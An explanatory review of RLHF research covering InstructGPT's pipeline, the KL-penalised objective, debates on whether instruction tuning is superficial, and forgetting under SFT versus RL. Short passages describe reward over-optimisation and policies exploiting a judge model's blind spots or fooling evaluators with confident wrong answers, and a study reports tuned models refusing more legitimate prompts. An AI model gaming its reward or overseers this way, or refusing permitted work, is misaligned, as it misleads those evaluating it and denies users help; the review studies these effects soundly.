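# Open research questions in reinforcement learning from human feedback: instruction tuning, preference data and RL algorithms

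## The stages of RLHF and the question open at each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with making the standard method popular. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, dates its first use on language models to 2019. The method is attractive because judging an answer is easier than specifying what makes one good. Most people can pick the better of two poems, for example, even though nobody has a formula for writing a good one.

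### From continuing to answering

Training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model continues the text, and an answer is only one plausible continuation. Lambert shows this by giving the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush but keeps going, mentioning the governor of Florida and then a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

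Sometimes the continuation contains no answer at all. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked the base model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story-writing assignments. This is a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, since one writing exercise often follows another. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a web page might have continued that way.

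GPT-3 did not lack the ability to answer, or not entirely. Ouyang and colleagues also show a question about a piece of code that GPT-3 turned into a multiple-choice quiz, and they add that GPT-3 answers the same question properly about half the time. (They chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples are no guide to how common it is.)

### InstructGPT's recipe

Most later pipelines descend from the three steps that Ouyang and colleagues laid out. The first is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors themselves and from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers, using the same next-token prediction loss as in pretraining. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass over the data, but they made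 16 passes because human ratings of the answers kept going up, so even at this stage the loss was a poor guide to what people thought of the answers.

The next stage is training the reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, so a single prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model began as a copy of a fine-tuned model, modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next token. The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the rankings by converting the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter language model,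 partly to save compute and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

Reward models trained on data from some groups of contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time, and the choices of contractors left out of the training data 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which needs prompts but no further human labels. The policy, which is the model in training viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, starts as the fine-tuned model and answers one of about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scores the complete answer. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits the size of each update, then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the rest. A penalty keeps the policy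 close to a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues found that this training made the model worse at several academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in ordinary pretraining updates recovered much of the lost performance, while a stronger penalty did not and also lowered the reward.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. A good prompt improved GPT-3's results, training on demonstrations improved them more, and reinforcement learning improved them further. The supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and reinforcement learning took 60, a small fraction of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

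OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded from this small share of compute, under 2%, that the procedure mostly "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. That is plausible, but it rests on an argument about compute, not a direct test of what the model could do before and after. Not every measure improved at every step, either. In the Interconnects newsletter post *How RLHF actually works* (June 2023), Lambert pointed out that, by the paper's own figures, the model invented facts more often after the reinforcement learning stage than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

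By 2026 the human reward model is only one of several sources of reward. Many pipelines now use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking a maths answer or running unit tests, and judge models, which are language models that grade answers, often against written criteria. They also use on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes an answer and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning that combines reward models, program checks and signals of task success. A common variant trains specialists separately and distils them into one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment, and the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five. Other teams skip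 stages. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five reinforcement learning runs with no supervised stage, four rewarded by a judge model's grades and one by hidden tests.

### What the reinforcement learning stage optimises

The classical objective fits on one line. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

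The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, it is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the probability the policy gives each answer and the probability the reference model gives it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

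This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives in a few lines:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal policy $\pi_\star$ gives each answer its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi_\star$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_\star$. No policy can affect the first term, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy does as well as $\pi_\star$.

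Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the second answer's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.74$, while the first keeps its 0.9, so after renormalising the second has a probability of about 0.45. At $\beta = 0.25$ the multiplier is $e^{4} \approx 55$ and the probability rises to about 0.86. At $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy still gives the worse answer more than half the time because the penalty for always giving the better one, $0.5 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.15$, is larger than the reward of 1, for a total of about −0.15. The reference model scores 0.1, and the optimal policy scores about 0.25.

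Adding the same constant to both rewards in the formula changes nothing, because renormalising cancels it. It therefore does no harm that comparisons between answers to a prompt cannot determine this constant. The size of the gap between the rewards does matter, because doubling it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. So two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. In practice, training can also miss a good answer whose probability is merely very low, because the algorithm learns only from rollouts (answers sampled during training) and may never sample it.

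### The research agenda in 2023

That last limit was one of Lambert's main complaints about the method in October 2023. In Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, Lambert argued that RLHF lacks exploration, in which a reinforcement learning system collects new kinds of experience for itself. The prompts and the reward model's training set are fixed, and nothing in the procedure encourages the policy to find something new, except perhaps a way of exploiting the reward model. The algorithm also treats a whole answer as a single action, so there is no sequence of decisions to examine for the one that led to success. Lambert wrote that the exploration consisted, in effect, of paying people to write data.

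Reinforcement learning used far less data and compute than pretraining did, and in the same post Lambert doubted that it was set up to use more. PPO is on-policy, so it updates on answers from the current policy and then mostly discards them. Methods that also learn from off-policy data, meaning answers from older policies or other sources, can learn more from each answer. Lambert expected reinforcement learning to be used less for learning from pairwise feedback and more for tasks with many steps. That prediction has held up well, since much of the 2026 work trains agents over long sequences of actions.

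The June post had left other questions open. Nobody outside the large companies knew how much results varied with the random seed, or how many trials a team should plan for. Chat products were collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but no one had built them robustly into training. Coverage was also a problem, because the reward model has to cover every kind of text the policy might write, and the prompts for reinforcement learning should cover the reward model's full range without going beyond it.

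In July 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also marked each problem as tractable or fundamental, calling it fundamental if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The tractable problems include unstable training and the loss of variety in a model's answers. The fundamental ones include people's inability to judge work on hard tasks and the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function. They acknowledge that the distinction between tractable and fundamental is not sharp.

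Casper and colleagues give an example of a problem that comes from the format of the data, so more careful labelling would not fix it. Answers of type A are worth 1, and evaluators always see that. Evaluators value type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook their merit in the other 60% and value them at 0. Type B has the higher average recorded value, 4 against 1, but type A wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons will score type A higher. The comparisons record which answer won but not by how much. Ratings on a scale would keep that information, but Casper and colleagues note that people use scales inconsistently and find them more tiring.

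Much of the research agenda consists of one question about each stage. What does instruction tuning change in a base model beyond the form of its answers? Do pairwise choices carry enough information about what people want, or does a reward model also need other kinds of feedback? Which properties of a reinforcement learning algorithm affect the finished model when the data and reward are held fixed?

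### Learned rewards and verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence on that last question comes from training on verifiable rewards, and it may not transfer to rewards learned from people, mainly because optimisation changes the answers the policy gives. A program that compares a final answer with the answer key works equally well on unfamiliar solutions. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers from an earlier policy, and Casper and colleagues observe that it tends to be inaccurate on answers unlike those pairs. Training moves the policy towards such answers, so the learned score can keep rising while the answers get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. If the reward of 1 in the two-answer example was the reward model's mistake, the arithmetic is the same, and at $\beta = 0.25$ the policy gives the bad answer 86% of the time.

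Whether RLHF needs a KL penalty can depend on the kind of reward. Casper and colleagues cite early experiments on learned rewards, in which language models trained without the penalty often ended up writing nonsense. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with a verifiable reward and the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ set to zero. The reward rises over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the reference model grows and then fluctuates without harm. This is a single run, but Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models of 2026, also omit the penalty. Omitting it would still be risky with a reward model trained on human preferences.

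Learned rewards are also noisier than programmatic checks. A reward model learns from people who disagree on about a quarter of pairs, and it adds errors of its own. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this noise, which might dominate the gradient, as a reason for avoiding learned rewards. That choice was possible only because every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check. An algorithm that does well on clean scores of 0 and 1 may still do badly on noisy, continuous ones, and a comparison run entirely on maths problems cannot show whether it will.

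Success is also harder to measure with a learned reward than with a verifiable one. When the reward is verifiable, researchers can measure accuracy by running the same program on new problems. Evaluating a model trained on a learned reward takes new human judgements, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, come from the same source as the training signal. If evaluators are fooled by confident wrong answers when they label the training pairs, they will also be fooled when they grade the finished model.

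A judge model can grade answers against a rubric, which reduces a vague judgement to nearly checkable items, such as whether a summary mentions a particular figure. The model still decides whether the answer meets each one. *PaperGym* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, and that grading takes several model calls for every rollout. The Nemotron runs nevertheless used judge-scored rewards without a KL penalty, a practice that developed with rewards computed by programs. Even those rewards are exact only about what the program checks, so code can pass every unit test and still fail on an input the tests don't include.

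## Measuring what instruction tuning changes in a base model

Instruction tuning trains a model on example answers, without a reward, and researchers still disagree about what it changes in the model. One view is that the model learns what an assistant's answer should look like, and already had any knowledge or skill the answer uses. Evidence against this view is that accuracy keeps rising as the number of examples grows. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

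### The training procedure

A training example starts as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The system message holds background instructions, the user messages hold the person's requests, and the assistant messages hold the answers. A chat template turns the list into one string of tokens, with special markers where each message begins and ends. When the finished model is in use, the string stops after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces the marker that closes the turn. Templates differ between model families, and Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* that a minor mismatch with the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) can break training.

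The loss is the one from pretraining, restricted to the assistant's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(z_t \mid z_{<t}).$$

Here $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the whole conversation, and $m_t$ is 1 inside the assistant's answers and 0 elsewhere, so the model reads the question but isn't trained to write questions. In a conversation with several turns, some teams train on every assistant message and others only on the last. Lambert gives a typical learning rate of $10^{-5}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining. The datasets have grown quickly. About 10,000 examples written by people could once produce a state-of-the-art model, whereas the Tülu 3 dataset had about 300 million tokens, and a year later the reasoning dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

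Every answer token counts equally in this sum, whether it belongs to a polite opening phrase, the year of a battle or the marker that ends the answer. A single update can therefore teach format, reasoning and facts together, and the loss alone cannot separate them.

### The case for a superficial change

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that instruction tuning changes little besides format. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

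They collected exactly 1,000. Stack Exchange supplied 400 and wikiHow 200, another 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the last 200 themselves, in a uniform tone. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this set for 15 passes and chose a checkpoint by hand, because the loss on held-out text did not track the quality of the answers. (Ouyang and colleagues had run into the same problem with InstructGPT.)

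Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. Data quality seems to explain part of this advantage. Zhou and colleagues separately trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered for quality and style or unfiltered, and the model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale.

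Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the next-token predictions of base models with those of their tuned versions and found that both ranked the same token first at most positions. Without changing the weights, they then gave the base models a fixed prompt containing instructions and a few examples, a method they call URIAL. The prompt considerably narrowed the gap between base and tuned models.

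However, agreement at most positions is weaker evidence than it seems. If two models agree on 95% of tokens, they still differ at about ten places in a 200-token answer, and the text after each one depends on which token was chosen. In a maths solution, one different digit can change the final answer. The URIAL result is harder to dismiss, because a prompt does not change the weights.

### Accuracy that keeps rising

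LIMA's test prompts were mostly open-ended requests, for which style matters a great deal. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on tasks with checkable answers, including grade-school maths (the GSM8K benchmark), coding, and questions that require chaining several facts. Their training sets ranged from 100 examples to as many as 10,000 where the data allowed. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 10, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. Accuracy therefore kept improving beyond a handful of examples, although the curve must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

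In their most telling comparison, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K maths problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from LIMA's own evaluation, preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the other's 0.24%. So a win rate can favour the less accurate model when the judge likes chatty answers. On questions that require chaining facts, however, the copy trained on that task was both more accurate (36% against 21%) and preferred more often (57% against 20%).

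Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. But a model may simply have become more reliable at maths it could already do some of the time, so better accuracy after maths training does not show that it has learned new maths.

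Lambert takes a similar position in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because a few thousand examples improve a narrow set of chat evaluations, and the gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. By contrast, base models trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on other reasoning tests too. Lambert still attributes most of the improvement to elicitation, the drawing out and strengthening of behaviour that pretraining left latent. For example, the second version of OLMoE Instruct raised its average evaluation score from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert adds that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

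### Task complexity

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score, rather than whether a skill is new.

In their definition a task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program whose expected score is at least $\delta$:

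$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same minimum length, but for programs that can also read a model's weights $\theta$, which do not count towards the length. For 90% on grade-school maths, $C(T_\delta)$ is presumably enormous, since the program has to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. If the program can use a capable model, a few lines that load and prompt it might be enough. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks with a high $C(T_\delta)$ need only a short program when it can use a pretrained model.

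No algorithm can compute these minima in general. What researchers can do is find a program that works, measure its length and its score, and conclude that the true complexity is no greater. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the Python script and whatever data it loads, but treat standard software libraries as free. They build their programs in three ways, which match the kinds of evidence that people had offered for the hypothesis:

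- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt contains worked examples, with a description of the task as well in the URIAL variant.
- **Training data.** The program stores a compressed set of examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The model itself serves as the compressor: a token to which it gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text that the model already finds likely costs very little.
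- **Adapter weights.** The program stores the result of training. It uses LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Each trained number takes 16 bits, or fewer in a variant that learns how much precision it needs.

The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, each taken at the end of its first pretraining stage. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, a test with instructions that software can check. For each task, the researchers plotted the best score they could reach at each program length. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training data in the middle of the range, and adapters among the longest.

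Given only the question, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The scripts for prompting and for training on examples alone take up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, so the maths-specific part is less than 200 bytes. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one ImageNet photograph, raised the same model to 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. The models needed larger programs for IFEval, where they reached their best scores with slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

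These results are compatible with the rising curves in Raghavendra and colleagues' work. Getting Olmo 3 32B to 72% on GSM8K takes very little information, but even the longest programs did not improve much on 78.4%, so getting close to a perfect score may take much more. Whether alignment is superficial therefore depends on the target score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints. The best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, so the programs were not solving the maths problems by themselves. To reach the pretrained model's best score, programs needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) on GSM8K and 25 million (3 megabytes) on IFEval. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, the score did not level off until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of a full copy of a 3-billion-parameter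 model at 16 bits per parameter. That figure may therefore reflect the methods they tried more than the task.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, made almost no difference. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. On this account, pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training lets a short program reach it. However, the post-training data for both models included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the drop in program length. They ran two other tasks to separate the effects.

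The strongest result here is that a pretrained model plus a program of a few hundred bytes can do grade-school maths fairly well, which rules out the idea that fine-tuning has to supply most of the skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a cut-off for how short a program, or how high a score, makes an adaptation superficial. They also cannot estimate a task's complexity when no model is given, so the total information a base model holds about the task remains unmeasured. The measure counts only the length of the final program, not the search for it, which can take hundreds of thousands of examples. A short program also need not be about style, because a couple of hundred bytes is enough to describe a method of solution.

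### Where in the network the changes lie

Fine-tuning a whole model alters billions of weights, but anyone who has the base model, the training script and the data can reproduce them all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K data at about 30 million bits, or one bit for every hundred parameters in SmolLM3. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much the model learned, though its location could still show which parts of the network are responsible for the adaptation.

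Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, along with Mistral 7B. They chose these families because each offers a base model and a version that has been through only supervised fine-tuning. They fed the same texts to both versions and compared the activations layer by layer. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), shows how similarly the two versions arrange the inputs relative to one another, with 1 meaning an identical arrangement. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation differed little between the two versions in most layers, but the difference rose sharply in the final five.

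The weights showed a similar pattern across layers. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the change in the attention weights was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one. The changes are largest near the output, where one would expect a change of format to appear.

Training only those layers works badly, however. Zhao and colleagues divided each network into five segments and trained LoRA adapters on different segments, keeping the number of adapter parameters nearly constant. For OLMo 2 7B, adapting one middle segment gave 37.5% on GSM8K, while spreading the adapters over all layers gave 28%. The gains at 13 and 32 billion parameters were only about three points. In the 1-billion-parameter model, adapting only the top segment gave 13.5%, below the 19% for all layers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly found that training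 only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions to establish cause and effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003, differences of one to three questions in a thousand. The researchers report that the trend held across models and datasets, but effects this small are weak evidence of where instruction following resides. The training experiments are better evidence, and suggest that maths performance depends on layers whose weights change only modestly.

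### Facts the base model does not hold

Weighting every answer token equally causes trouble when an example answer contains a fact the base model does not know. Suppose an example gives the year an obscure composer died. The loss raises the probability of that year, but one example is rarely enough for the model to learn the fact. Thousands of such examples can instead teach the model to supply a precise year whenever a question calls for one. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites several controlled studies, including one by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on unknown facts increased hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. It also cites a different explanation, that fine-tuning interferes with facts the model had already learned.

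Becker and colleagues tested a remedy they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, which removes facts the base model doesn't know from the example answers before training. In their method, Recall Rewrite, they broke each answer in 3,468 conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset into separate claims. A teacher model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. The teacher then rewrote the example without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. For Qwen 3 4B, 79.4% of the factual claims counted as known.

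The trained models wrote biographies of 500 people, and other language models checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the results, with the numbers of unsupported claims calculated from the other columns. FLAME trains on the base model's own answers to factual prompts, and UNIT-cut removes claims that the base model gives a low probability.

| Base model and training data | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
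|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, original answers | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, FLAME | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Qwen 3 4B, UNIT-cut | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |
| OLMo 3 7B, original answers | 5,347 | about 9,000 | 37.3% | 3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite | 3,730 | about 4,200 | 47.3% | 120 |

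Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of Qwen's false claims but also half of the true ones, mostly because the model refused half the requests. UNIT-cut removed a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones, which would be better for many products. On a second benchmark, with 500 entities from more varied fields, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2% for Qwen and from 77.9% to 82.7% for OLMo.

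FActScore, a popular summary score, makes the biography result look more dramatic. Qwen's score rises from 34.1 to 76.4, but FActScore counts a refusal as a perfect answer, so the 252 refusals alone contribute 50 points. The biographies the model did write average about 52. Becker and colleagues say the higher score reflects a more cautious policy and should not be read as better factual writing at equal coverage.

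To test the cause directly, they kept the prompts and the numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302) fixed, and varied only how many of the factual claims were known. With all claims known, 51.8% of Qwen's biographical claims were supported. With half known the share was 39.5%, and with none it was 39.1%. Most of the damage had thus already happened at half, which suggests that a partial clean-up may achieve little. The refusals are just as interesting. All three models had seen 302 examples of refusing, yet they refused 214, 13 and 4 of the biography requests. Showing a model refusals seems to do little as long as its other examples reward guessing. (The answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, which the experiment did not control for.)

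The side effects on other tasks were small. Qwen's score on IFEval fell from 57.5% to 54.3% because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly creative writing. It refused 66.3% of questions about invented concepts, up from 43.9%, but it also refused more questions that had answers.

In the official OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, the supported share on biographies also rises in later stages of training, from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after training on preference pairs and 51.8% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Refusals rise too, from 9 to 200 and then 229. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the gains from cleaner examples add to the gains from these stages.

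### What to test before and after tuning

A tester should first score the base model twice, once with the question alone and once with a fixed prompt that adds a few worked examples, and then compare the tuned model with the better result. A 545-byte prompt of this kind raised the Olmo 3 32B base model from under 30% to 72.2% on GSM8K, and a tester who left it out would credit that whole gain to tuning. The tuned model should be tested with the chat template it was trained with, since a wrong template can make it look worse than it is.

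Studies that report a win rate should also report accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, at several training set sizes. Raghavendra and colleagues classified the errors of the base model and of models tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set, which is enough to show whether formatting errors have stopped falling while reasoning errors continue to fall. If the tuning data includes a benchmark's own training set, testers also need a task that the data does not cover. Sampling several answers per prompt is better than sampling one, because pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct) can show a loss of diversity that single-answer accuracy would miss.

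For factual accuracy, it is useful to count supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals separately. Questions with false premises or invented terms show whether the model refuses the right questions. A rise in factual accuracy does not prove that tuning added facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to recall a relevant event before answering, using data with no news from after its pretraining cutoff. Its accuracy on direct questions about 100 events after that cutoff still rose from 8% to 32%. Asking the base model about the same fact in several wordings, as Becker and colleagues did, gives a better idea of what it knew before tuning.

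When tuning seems to have removed a skill, a tester can fine-tune the model briefly on that skill and see how quickly it returns. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained a behaviour into models, weakened it with later fine-tuning and then trained it again. The models relearned it faster than they had learned it the first time, so some trace must have survived.

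## Choosing between imitation and reinforcement: generalisation and forgetting

A team that wants a model to get better at maths can train it to imitate worked solutions, or let it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Either method usually raises scores on problems like those in the training set. Researchers disagree about whether the skill carries over to other kinds of problem and how much the model loses of its earlier abilities. The prevailing view in 2025 was that imitation generalises less well and causes more forgetting. Several later experiments suggest that much of the difference came from the worked solutions used for imitation rather than the training method.

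### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which distribution supplies the samples. For a target distribution $P$ and a policy $\pi$, the two versions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The forward KL, on the left, averages over answers from the target, while the reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) matches SFT to the forward KL and RL with a KL penalty to the reverse KL. In SFT, the target is the distribution of example answers. The loss, $-\sum_y P(y)\log\pi(y)$, equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the examples, which training cannot change, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL. In RL with a KL penalty, the target is the optimal policy $\pi_\star$, which is the reference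 model reweighted by reward, and raising the objective lowers the reverse KL.

Suppose the target gives answers A and C a probability of 49.5% each and answer B 1%, and the policy has only two options. It can give all three answers equal probability, or put 98% on A and 1% on each of the others. Forward KL is lower for the even policy (0.36) than for the concentrated one (1.59), which almost never gives answer C. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated policy (0.63) than for the even one (0.91), which gives the poor answer B a third of the time. Forward KL is therefore called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution. If the policy could match the target exactly, doing so would reduce both divergences to zero, so the direction matters only when the policy falls short of the target.

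This predicts that SFT will produce many kinds of answer, including some poor ones, and that RL will settle on fewer kinds. In the experiments, however, RL forgot less than SFT, although a mass-covering objective might be expected to preserve old behaviour and a mode-seeking one to drop whatever earns no reward.

### Forgetting and on-policy data

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and RL. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a coding test. Longer or more aggressive training tends to increase both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens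 of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two. With RL, scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT those scores fell, most sharply in the maths runs, where even small gains in maths came with substantial drops on the benchmarks.

SFT trains the model to cover the distribution of its example answers. Examples for a new task contain none of the model's other behaviour, so the loss does nothing to protect it. The RL target $\pi_\star$ is a reweighted copy of the reference model, so it keeps much of what that model did. The tempting argument overlooks this difference, and it also relies on a policy with a single peak, which has to move away from old behaviour to reach new behaviour. A large model has many peaks and can shift the one for the new task while leaving the rest alone.

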